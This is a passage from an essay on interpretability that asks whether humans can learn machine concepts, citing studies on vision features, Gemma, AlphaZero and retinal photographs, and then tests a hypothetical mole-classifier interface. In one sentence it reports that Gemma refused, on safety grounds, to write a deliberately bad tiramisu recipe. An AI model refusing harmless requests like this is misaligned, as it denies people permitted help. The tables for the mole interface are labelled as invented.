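Every foundation model scored below the label-trained model of the same size on all three measures of understanding. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although they were worst at locating them and agreed least about what the features represented. Their confidence was therefore a poor measure of how well they understood a feature.

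More capable models did not have more understandable features. Colin and colleagues compared the scores with how well the models classified images, divided images into regions and grouped the parts of an object, and found no significant correlation. But with only six models, a correlation has to be at least about 0.8 in either direction to be significant. Most of the correlations with the first two abilities were between −0.5 and −0.8, so the study can't rule out that more capable models are harder to understand, and it gives no evidence that they are easier.

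Models that agreed with people about broad similarities, as measured by the THINGS judgments, had more understandable features, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.85. Models that agreed with people about fine differences, or relied on the same parts of an image as people do, did not have clearly more understandable features. The strongest predictor was how tightly a feature's activity was concentrated in one part of the image, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.99. The link with THINGS is less certain than the link with concentration, because it only just passed the test for significance, it was one of 27 correlations, and a second set of broad judgments gave weaker correlations of 0.6 to 0.71 that did not pass.

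The choice of features may also have favoured the label-trained models. Colin and colleagues selected features that mattered for predicting ImageNet labels, which mostly name the main object in a picture. Training on labels may make such features respond to that object, in which case people would do well by clicking on it or naming it, without understanding much about the feature. The scoring of descriptions also shares a weakness with the "aeroplane" label, because it checks a sentence only against the images that activate a feature most strongly.

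Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may get part of their ability from features that people can't easily understand. That is possible, but a low score could also occur because the heatmaps were uninformative or because the autoencoder mixed two simple features together.

### Concepts that only one side has

Kim describes the general situation with two overlapping sets, $M$ for the concepts that machines have and $H$ for those that people have:

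$$\text{shared}=M\cap H,\qquad \text{human-only}=H-M,\qquad \text{machine-only}=M-H$$

Concept vectors can find only concepts that people already have, because people have to choose the examples. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) adds that even apparently shared concepts would probably turn out to differ on closer inspection. It discusses a unit in a language model that OpenAI called the "sentiment neuron" because it roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The paper argues that an ordinary word encourages us to assume that the unit does what we mean by the word. It suggests writing "sentiment" with a subscript $M$ as a reminder that how the machine uses the concept still has to be worked out.

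Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for machine concepts and teaching machines new words for human ones. A useful word is less detailed than a full account of the network's calculations but more specific than "thing", and it combines with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat". It also has to name something the learner can grasp, a condition they borrow from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a zone between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help.

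One objection is that the problem will solve itself, because larger models trained on more data will come to share our concepts. There is little evidence for this, at least for vision. More capable models did not have more understandable features in the 2026 study, and the dimensions that models share with one another predicted people's odd-one-out choices only modestly better than guessing. Hewitt and colleagues reply to the objection that adversarial examples will probably persist, and that machines which outperform people will widen the gap. The second point is weaker than it looks, because outperforming people may not require new concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) lists three possible sources of superhuman ability: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. Only the last clearly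 requires new concepts.

Another objection is that existing words are enough, since we can always write a longer description. Hewitt and colleagues largely accept this, but reply that long descriptions are too cumbersome to use in further sentences, as we would find if we had to do without the word "house". This is a good argument that new words would be useful, but it doesn't establish the claim in the paper's title that we can't understand AI without them. "Shiny tube with horizontal bars" is clumsy, but we could tell from it what the imaginary feature responds to. A new word would be indispensable only where no description works, and there, as with alien content, we would still have to learn what the word means.

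Hewitt and colleagues tested the idea on Google's language model Gemma rather than on a vision model. They added a word to its vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers that represent that word. One word stood for the human idea of variety. Without it, Gemma nearly always answered 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number. With the new word in the request, the guesses became much more varied.

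A second word worked in the opposite direction, standing for what Gemma itself rates as a good answer. When asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma produced ones it scored at 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, it refused on safety grounds, and refusals were often among its lowest-rated answers. Readers can learn something about Gemma's standard from this, but the experiment measured whether the word controlled the model, not whether people came to understand it. The method also could not apply directly to an ordinary image classifier, which takes no written requests.

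### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues tested whether people could learn a machine's concepts, though in chess rather than vision. They used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, without any human games. It combines a neural network with a search through possible moves and replies.

To find candidate concepts, Schut and colleagues compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that it had considered and rejected. They looked for a direction $v$ in the network's representation space, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

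$$v\cdot z^{+}_{t}\ \ge\ v\cdot z^{-}_{t}\quad\text{at every step } t$$

where $z^{+}_t$ is the network's code for the position in the preferred line and $z^{-}_t$ its code for the position in the rejected one. If the search chose one line over another because of some concept, such a direction may capture it. They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts would be advanced ones.

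Schut and colleagues then filtered the candidate concepts for teachability and novelty. They kept a concept only if they could teach it to an earlier version of the network that rarely chose the right moves for it, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test the rest for novelty, they recorded the network's codes for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild its direction more accurately from the codes for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

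Four grandmasters took part, three rated between 2700 and 2800 and one just below. Each first tried to find the best move in puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The study reports percentages, from which we can work out the numbers of puzzles.

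| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All of them improved, though one did so by only one puzzle. Without an untaught group for comparison, we can't tell whether the second set of puzzles was simply easier. The players may also have learned something general about AlphaZero's style, such as to consider moves that look unnatural, rather than the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues had checked for this with the student network, which learned a concept faster from examples of it than from random positions. They did not repeat the check with people.

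One player solved none of four puzzles before studying a concept and two of four afterwards. One of the puzzles for this concept called for a bishop move that provokes the opponent into advancing a pawn. The advance looks harmless, but it weakens the king's defences enough for a queen sacrifice to work several moves later. The teaching apparently failed for another concept, which involved giving up material in return for space. A player who had found AlphaZero's move in the first round missed it in the last.

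These concepts may not have been unique to the machine, since grandmasters already know about provoking pawn moves and sacrificing queens. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero differs mainly in which ideas it treats as relevant to a position, because it never learned human rules of thumb such as getting the king to safety early. If so, the players were learning to combine and weight concepts they already had in new ways. That would be closer to the case of the fox, the starfish and the cat than to learning a concept with no human counterpart.

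### Reading a patient's sex from the retina

The nearest visual equivalent comes from eye medicine, where neural networks can tell men from women in photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Ophthalmologists can't do this better than chance. The best-known network trained on nearly 1.8 million photographs, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, and reached an AUC of 0.97. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a network gives a higher "male" score to a randomly chosen man's photograph than to a randomly chosen woman's, so guessing would give 0.5.

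Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, tried to find out what such a network uses and to teach it to people. They further trained VGG-16 on photographs of healthy eyes from a collection of 4,746, then made heatmaps and other visualisations of its decisions. These show where in an image the network's evidence lies but not what it is, so the researchers used them only as a source of ideas for a list of 14 specific differences that might exist between men's and women's retinas.

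Nine of the 14 proposed differences appeared in a new set of 100 photographs, and five of those nine appeared again in another 400. In men, the blood vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more nodes, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, was also darker in men. The second round of testing matters because, with enough hypotheses, some will pass by chance. Delavari and colleagues criticise an earlier study for testing about 40 measurements on one dataset without allowing for this. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of 40 would pass even if none were real.

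Delavari and colleagues then showed the differences to 26 ophthalmologists in a brief training session. Before the training, the ophthalmologists had done no better than chance or than 31 non-experts. Afterwards, their average score rose by more than two and a half times the typical spread in scores (an effect size of 2.63). Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) reports that the non-experts improved too, which suggests that the task didn't depend on medical knowledge.

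So people can learn to make a visual distinction that a network made first, but it is less clear that they learned the network's own features. The ophthalmologists may have used different features to reach the same answers. "More branches" and "darker" are ordinary human concepts, and the tests on new photographs showed that men's and women's eyes differ in these ways, but not that VGG-16 relies on these differences. To show that, researchers would have to alter the branches or the brightness in a photograph and see whether the network's answer changed.

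### Features that predict well and stay opaque

The network may use more than these five differences. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that a formula based on known clinical measurements, such as vessel angles and optic disc shape, reached an AUC of 0.78 in young adults, compared with 0.93 and 0.97 for two networks. A 2026 study, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, still describes the features behind the networks' predictions as elusive. It compares them to moves in chess and Go that a program recommends without a clear reason.

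A network may succeed because it has found features that hold up well on new data but that no person has the concepts to understand or even identify. Scientists could then predict things they do not understand. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, by the philosopher Florian Boge (2024), names this problem after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people around him. AI researchers use "Clever Hans" for the opposite case, in which a network succeeds through accidental features of its data.

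Boge hesitates to call such features concepts. On the modest account he uses, a concept must combine freely with others and be usable when the thing it represents is absent. A dog that can treat the same neighbour as a hunting partner one day and a threat the next may have concepts of both roles. Networks, in his view, have "functional concept proxies", internal structures that serve some of the functions of concepts but fail in ways that concepts would not. If he is right, a network could hardly explain its discovery to us, because it wouldn't represent the discovery in a form that could be used in an explanation.

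We can test the network on photographs from elsewhere to see whether it uses real features or quirks of its training data. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that the network with an AUC of 0.93 correctly classified 86.5% of photographs from the same source as its training data, but 78.6% of those from another source. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of only 0.80 for a different network, trained on a mixed group of patients. Part of the networks' advantage over the clinical measurements may therefore depend on one collection of photographs or on healthy eyes. The first network kept most of its accuracy on new data, so some of the features are real, but they may be too subtle for people ever to use by eye, like many non-robust features.

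In *Explainable AI*, Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) are more hopeful, arguing that people can learn from models by combining explanation methods with causal reasoning, which means working out what would change if one factor were altered and the rest left alone. The retinal study partly supports this, since it turned an unexplained ability into five findings that anyone can check. But Delavari and colleagues could test only differences that someone had thought of and knew how to measure. Their list of 14 could not have included a feature that fits no existing measurement, which is the kind that worries Boge. We could estimate how much such features matter by putting the five known differences into a simple formula and comparing its accuracy with the network's on the same photographs.

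## Testing whether a translation interface works

A translation interface is a translation map together with the display, words or controls through which people use it. To validate one, we need evidence that it preserves the distinctions people need for a stated use, over a stated range of images. Losing a distinction counts against the interface only if people need that distinction for the stated use and the loss occurs on images within the stated range.

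In an invented example, a clinic has a network that labels photographs of moles "suspicious" or "harmless". An interface converts the network's code for each photograph into scores from 0 to 10 for an irregular border, uneven colour and asymmetry, and shows how much each score contributed to the label. The developers fitted this conversion to dermatologists' scores for several thousand photographs. Doctors will use the interface to decide when to overrule the network, so it has to distinguish moles labelled suspicious because of their borders from those labelled suspicious because of the lighting or the camera. It can ignore the difference between two shades of brown if that difference never affects the label. Its stated range of use is adults' moles photographed with the clinic's current camera.

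Agreement between the interface's scores and the doctors' supports the translation only if a bad translation would probably have led to disagreement. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) likewise argues that agreement with the data is not enough to support the claim that networks recognise images as people do, unless the method could have shown that claim to be false. An interface can go wrong in several ways, and no single test would catch them all.

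### New images and shuffled pairs

Testing a map on new photographs shows whether it has memorised its training data. A random split of one collection is an easy test, because both parts contain the same kinds of mole and come from the same camera. A harder test leaves a whole category, such as moles on the soles of the feet, out of the training data. A map that has only learned the typical scores for each familiar category will fail this test.

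Testing a network on photographs from another source can expose shortcuts it has learned. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) gives the example of a network that separates pets from wild animals. Pets tend to be photographed by their owners with phones, and wild animals by professionals with better cameras, so the network could succeed by detecting traces of the camera. It would then agree with people about new photographs from the same collection without using any of the features that people use.

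The map needs to be tested on unfamiliar images even if the network is accurate on them, because the network could give the right answers on images where the translation of its code had failed. According to *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted photographs, the best vision models now match or slightly surpass people on many distortions, and typically do better than people when something covers part of the picture or changes its brightness. Choksi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Effectively robust models better explain brain data on out of distribution stimuli* that it is unclear how far matches between networks and brains extend beyond natural images.

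We can use a shuffled baseline, as in the comparisons of vision and language models, but we have to refit the map after each shuffle of the human scores. For the moles, an ordinary shuffle is too easy to beat. Dermatologists presumably give suspicious moles higher border scores than harmless ones, so a map that captured only the diagnosis would beat it. If we shuffle scores only among moles with the same diagnosis, the baseline keeps the difference between suspicious and harmless moles. To beat this baseline, the map has to predict which of two suspicious moles has the more irregular border.

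### How well two people agree

If two dermatologists' border scores correlate at 0.75, an interface whose scores correlate at 0.72 with one of theirs agrees with that dermatologist nearly as well as the other does. Without the correlation between the dermatologists for comparison, a reader might mistake 0.72 for a failure or 0.50 for a success.

An interface will usually correlate better with the average scores of ten dermatologists than with the scores of one, because the average is less noisy. If an interface is tested against the average, its result should be compared with how well one dermatologist predicts the average of the others.

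Agreement between individuals can also show how flexible the map should be. To find the strictest maps that still work between individuals, Thobani and colleagues give each candidate a specificity score,

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is the average dissimilarity, after mapping, between one animal's responses in a brain area and other animals' responses in the same area, and $b$ is the average dissimilarity to responses in other areas. With invented numbers, a very strict map might give $a=0.8$ and $b=0.9$, for a score of 0.11, because it fails to recognise the same area in two animals. A very loose one might give 0.15 and 0.25, for a score of 0.40, because it makes every area look alike. A map between these extremes, with 0.2 and 0.6, would score 0.67.

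Thobani and colleagues found that a map between brains can be too strict, using recordings from 31 mice that covered six brain areas and 118 visual stimuli. Matching individual neurons predicted a new mouse's responses less accurately than linear regression did, and was worse at telling the areas apart. A map that allowed for the neurons' non-linear responses predicted best. For the mole interface, the equivalent step is to find out what converts one dermatologist's scores into another's. If some doctors simply score more harshly than others and rescaling is enough to correct for it, a map that needs much more than rescaling to match a doctor is probably adding something of its own.

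*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* turns the agreement between individuals into a formal pass mark. Given a measure of distance $\mathcal{M}$ and responses $X_i$ from each individual $i$, it compares two sets of distances:

$$\{\mathcal{M}(X_i,X_j): i\neq j\}\quad\text{and}\quad\{\mathcal{M}(X_m,X_i)\}$$

One test compares the distances between individuals with the distances from the model $m$ to each individual. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger. By this standard, models have little room left to improve on some older benchmarks. They reach about 90% of the agreement between animals on a standard set of recordings from the macaque inferior temporal cortex, but fall far short of the agreement between animals in a frontal area of the monkey brain.

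Small samples make the statistical part too easy to pass. Three monkeys give three distances between animals and three between the model and an animal. Six distances can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so the smallest $p$-value that a two-sided rank test can give is 2/20, or 0.10. No model, however poor, could fail at the usual 5% threshold. The paper accepts that limited or noisy data can make the test too lenient, but attributes this to the data rather than the test. Developers could avoid the problem by stating in advance how far the model's distances may exceed those between animals, and requiring evidence that they stay within that margin.

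### There and back

A translation can match people well and still leave out most of what the network uses. To find out, we can translate the network's code into human terms, translate the result back, and check whether the network still gives the same answer. If $T$ is the map into human terms, $S$ is the map back and $g$ is the part of the network that turns its code $m(x)$ into an answer, we count how often

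$$g\big(S(T(m(x)))\big)=g\big(m(x)\big)$$

If the network relies on a fine skin texture that none of the interface's three scores reflects, $T$ discards the texture, $S$ can't restore it, and some of the answers change. The test should use only what the display shows. If the interface shows whole numbers but the computer sends back scores with ten decimal places, the decimals could carry information about the texture that no user sees.

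Translating with $T$ and then back with $S$ can detect lost information but not mislabelled features. If $T$ labels the border feature "colour" and the colour feature "border", and $S$ reverses the mistake, every answer comes back unchanged.

Reverse predictivity, the prediction of a network's units from brain responses, can also reveal network features that the human representation lacks. In the mouse data, stricter maps were better at separating rival models when the models predicted the brains, but worse when the brains predicted the models. When Thobani and colleagues averaged the two directions, the mapping methods separated the models about equally well. Testing in only one direction can therefore mislead researchers about which kind of map is more demanding.

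### Images on which rival maps disagree

Rival explanations often fit ordinary images equally well, so the best-fitting model may not be the right one. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) notes that some earlier checks on such comparisons used noise-free network activations. Those checks don't show that the comparisons would identify the right model from human data.

Golan and colleagues deal with this by making images on which models disagree, which they call controversial stimuli. To set model A against model B, they choose two classes, such as the digits 7 and 3, and score an image $x$ by

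$$c(x)=\min\{p_A(7\mid x),\,p_B(3\mid x)\}$$

If model A gives the digit 7 a probability of 0.95 and model B gives 3 a probability of 0.90, the image scores 0.90. The score is the smaller of the two probabilities, so it is high only when both models are confident. The version used also requires each model to reject the other's digit. The optimization starts from random noise and adjusts the image to raise the score. A person's answer to the resulting image can't match both models, so it must count against at least one of them.

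In the first experiment, 30 people judged 720 of these images, made using nine digit-recognising models, along with 100 ordinary handwritten digits. Over the whole set, a model that learns what each digit looks like predicted their judgments best. On the ordinary digits alone, models that learn only to tell digits apart did better, so a test using only those digits would have led to the opposite conclusion. No model predicted people's judgments as well as other people's judgments did.

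Choosing stimuli for which models make different predictions can also help distinguish models that share an architecture. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) compared six networks with the same architecture but trained on different tasks, using face-similarity judgments from 864 people. No two models differed significantly on randomly chosen computer-generated faces seen from the front. On pairs of faces chosen to make the models' predictions differ, two of the networks trained on synthetic faces did clearly worse than the other four. With photorealistic faces, however, random samples were enough to put one model ahead of the rest.

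Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, applied the method to four classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes. They searched among the outputs of an image generator, so that every picture would contain something like an object, and kept 1,008 pictures that two of the classifiers labeled differently. Sixty people chose between the two labels for these pictures. On the pictures made to target it, each classifier matched a participant's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

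Those four scores look worse than they are because they had to average about 50%. The two targeted classifiers always gave opposite answers, so every human choice matched exactly one of them. One classifier could still have scored much higher than the others. In a simulation where people answered as one classifier would, that classifier scored about 86%. The real scores show that none of the four was much closer to people than the others.

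The 17 other classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested better indicate how much classifiers differ from people, because the search had not targeted them. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% between two participants. But the pictures were chosen to be divisive, so this gap doesn't measure how often the classifiers would disagree with people about ordinary photographs.

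To use the method on an interface, developers can fit two maps to the same set of dermatologists' scores, then search for pictures that get a border score of 8 from one map and 2 from the other. Dermatologists then score those pictures, which shows which map's border scores, if either's, match their own.

### Changing the feature

A translation interface can predict well just because two features tend to occur together. If moles with irregular borders also tend to be dark, the interface could attribute the network's output to the border when the network uses only the darkness. To check, we can change the feature and see whether the other system responds as the interface predicts. For example, we can edit a photograph to smooth the mole's border without changing its colour or size, then compare the drop in the network's suspicion rating with the drop the interface predicted. A similar edit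 to the skin beside the mole should make little difference.

Researchers have tried a more direct version in monkeys. Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-guided microstimulation steers primate visual behavior*, used a network whose units lie on a flat sheet, with similar units close together, as they are in the cortex. The experiment had four steps:

1. They recorded responses to 4,000 images from electrodes in each monkey's inferior temporal cortex, then found the position on the network's sheet where a simulated grid of electrodes gave the most similar responses.
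2. For each recording site, they generated series of seven images that gradually changed in the way the site was sensitive to.
3. They simulated an electric current at each site in the network and picked the sites and series for which the network predicted the largest effect on choices.
4. They applied a real current at the matching electrodes while the monkey judged which end of the series an image resembled more.

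In the first experiment, sites where the network predicted larger effects tended to have larger actual effects, with a correlation of 0.58 in one monkey and 0.53 in the other. But the average shift in the monkeys' choices was not significantly different from zero. In the second experiment, which used one monkey because the other's electrodes were failing, stimulation shifted choices in the intended direction ($p=0.043$). The average shift was about two-thirds of the typical spread (an effect size of 0.67). But the predicted and actual effects at each site were almost uncorrelated (0.09).

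Neither experiment therefore showed both a reliable effect and a reliable prediction of its size. Mehrer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test randomly chosen sites and series. This matters because they built each series from recordings of the site itself, so stimulating any site might push choices along its own series, even without a network to choose it. The study suggests that this kind of causal test is feasible, but it is weak evidence that this mapping is correct.

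A less invasive method is to change the image a person sees rather than intervene in the brain directly. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) used a network fitted to people's fMRI responses to generate images that should activate chosen visual areas. When people viewed the images in a scanner, those areas responded as intended. This is a stronger result than predicting responses to existing photographs. However, a generated image differs from other images in many ways, so this method does not isolate a single feature as editing a border does.

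### Whether users can predict the network

An interface may pass all these tests and still mislead its users, for instance if they read a border score of 7 as a diagnosis. We can check by asking them to predict the network's answers. Users study one set of photographs with the network's answers and the interface's scores. They then predict the network's answers to a new set with the interface switched off, since its scores could give the answers away. A second group studies the same photographs and answers without the scores. A third group studies them with scores that belong to other photographs, which shows whether any plausible-looking explanation would have helped as much.

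The choice of test pictures matters too. If a doctor and the network are each right 90% of the time, independently of each other, they will agree on 82% of moles. The doctor can then predict the network fairly well by giving their own diagnosis, without understanding how it works. If the test pictures are chosen so that the network is wrong on half of them, this strategy does no better than chance.

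We shouldn't rely on users' own impressions instead, since confidence was a poor guide to understanding in the study by Colin and colleagues.

### The mole interface gets a new camera

The table gives invented results for the mole interface. The clinic tested the interface first on photographs from its original camera, and again after buying a new one.

| Test | Present camera | New camera |
|---|---|---|
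| New photographs, correlation with a dermatologist's border scores | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| Moles on the soles, which the developers left out of the fitting | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Shuffled baseline, within each diagnosis | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Two dermatologists with each other | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| There and back, share of the network's answers that stay the same | 93% | 91% |
| Pictures that divide rival maps, share where dermatologists side with the interface | 78% | 47% |
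| Smoothed border, predicted and actual fall in suspicion | 20 and 17 points | 20 and 3 points |
| Users' predictions of the network, without and with the interface | 58% and 74% | 57% and 49% |

With the current camera, the interface does well on every test. Its score is close to the agreement between two dermatologists, but 100 test photographs are too few to show which figure is higher, since the 95% confidence interval around 0.72 would run from 0.61 to 0.80.

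The new camera sharpens its pictures, which leaves a thin dark outline around every mole. The network's border feature responds to this outline, so the interface reports an irregular border on smooth, round moles. A dermatologist might then defer to the network, believing it had detected something about the mole. Users who study these scores also wrongly expect the network to classify smooth moles as harmless, and they predict its answers less well than people who never saw the interface.

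Two of the tests fail to detect the fault. The interface still beats the shuffled baseline, because truly irregular borders still affect the feature a little. The round trip also succeeds, because a false "border 9" translates back into a strong border feature and the network gives the same answer. The two dermatologists agree with each other as much as before, which rules out the explanation that the new pictures are harder to judge.

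The rival-map test could have revealed the problem before the camera changed. The developers had searched only the clinic's own photographs for pictures on which the rival maps disagreed. If they had also searched edited versions of those photographs, they might have found a smooth mole with a dark outline.

The clinic can claim that, for adults' moles photographed with the current camera, the interface reports border irregularity about as well as a second dermatologist would and helps users predict the network's behaviour. The clinic can't yet say the same of colour and asymmetry, because it has tested only the border scores in detail. It has to refit the map and repeat the tests before it makes any claim about the new camera. None of these results show that the network's diagnoses are correct, which would have to be checked against biopsies.

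### When there is no human equivalent

The interface gave three scores for every photograph because it had no other possible output. If a feature matches none of the available terms, such an interface still returns the closest match, and users can't distinguish it from a good one. The interface should be able to report "no human equivalent". Users of the new camera needed a different message, "this photograph is outside the tested range".

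A finding that a feature has no human equivalent is always provisional. In practice, it means that no description people have tried predicts the feature well enough on new images. Other people, or the same people using a larger vocabulary, might find one that does.

The people who supply the data also need the option to say that no label fits. Golan and colleagues let participants rate every digit as absent, and adapted the networks so that they could do the same. Reznik and colleagues made participants pick one of two labels, though they could mark their choice as a guess. A map fitted to such forced choices has no examples of pictures that fit neither label. Giving a network the option to reject every label, along with examples of when to do so, may still not be enough. One of the networks that Golan and colleagues tested had trained on pictures that were not digits, and it still detected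 digits in patterns that meant nothing to people.

We therefore have to measure how well an interface refuses. Suppose we test it on 200 of a network's features. People have found descriptions that predict the feature on new images for 140 of them, but not for the other 60. The table shows invented results for an interface that refuses whenever its confidence in a translation is below a threshold.

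| Threshold | Correct translations | False translations | Needless refusals | Justified refusals | False share of translations given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 126 | 74 | 0 | 0 | 37% |
| Moderate | 112 | 23 | 20 | 45 | 17% |
| High | 84 | 6 | 53 | 57 | 7% |

The false share alone would be misleading, because an interface could keep it near zero by refusing almost everything. So would the number of refusals alone, because it doesn't separate justified refusals from needless ones.

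The best threshold depends on the use. If a false translation costs $c$ times as much as a needless refusal, and justified refusals cost nothing, the high threshold is better than the moderate one when

$$6c+53<23c+20$$

that is, when $c$ is above about 1.9. A dermatologist who might dismiss a melanoma because of a false translation should probably accept the extra refusals. Someone who only wants a rough description of a photo collection might prefer the moderate threshold.

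A threshold chosen with one camera may not work with another. The network's border feature had a good human equivalent in the clinic's original photographs, so an interface that assessed only the feature would still translate it confidently when the outlines appeared. The interface would also have to check whether each photograph resembled the ones the developers had tested it on.
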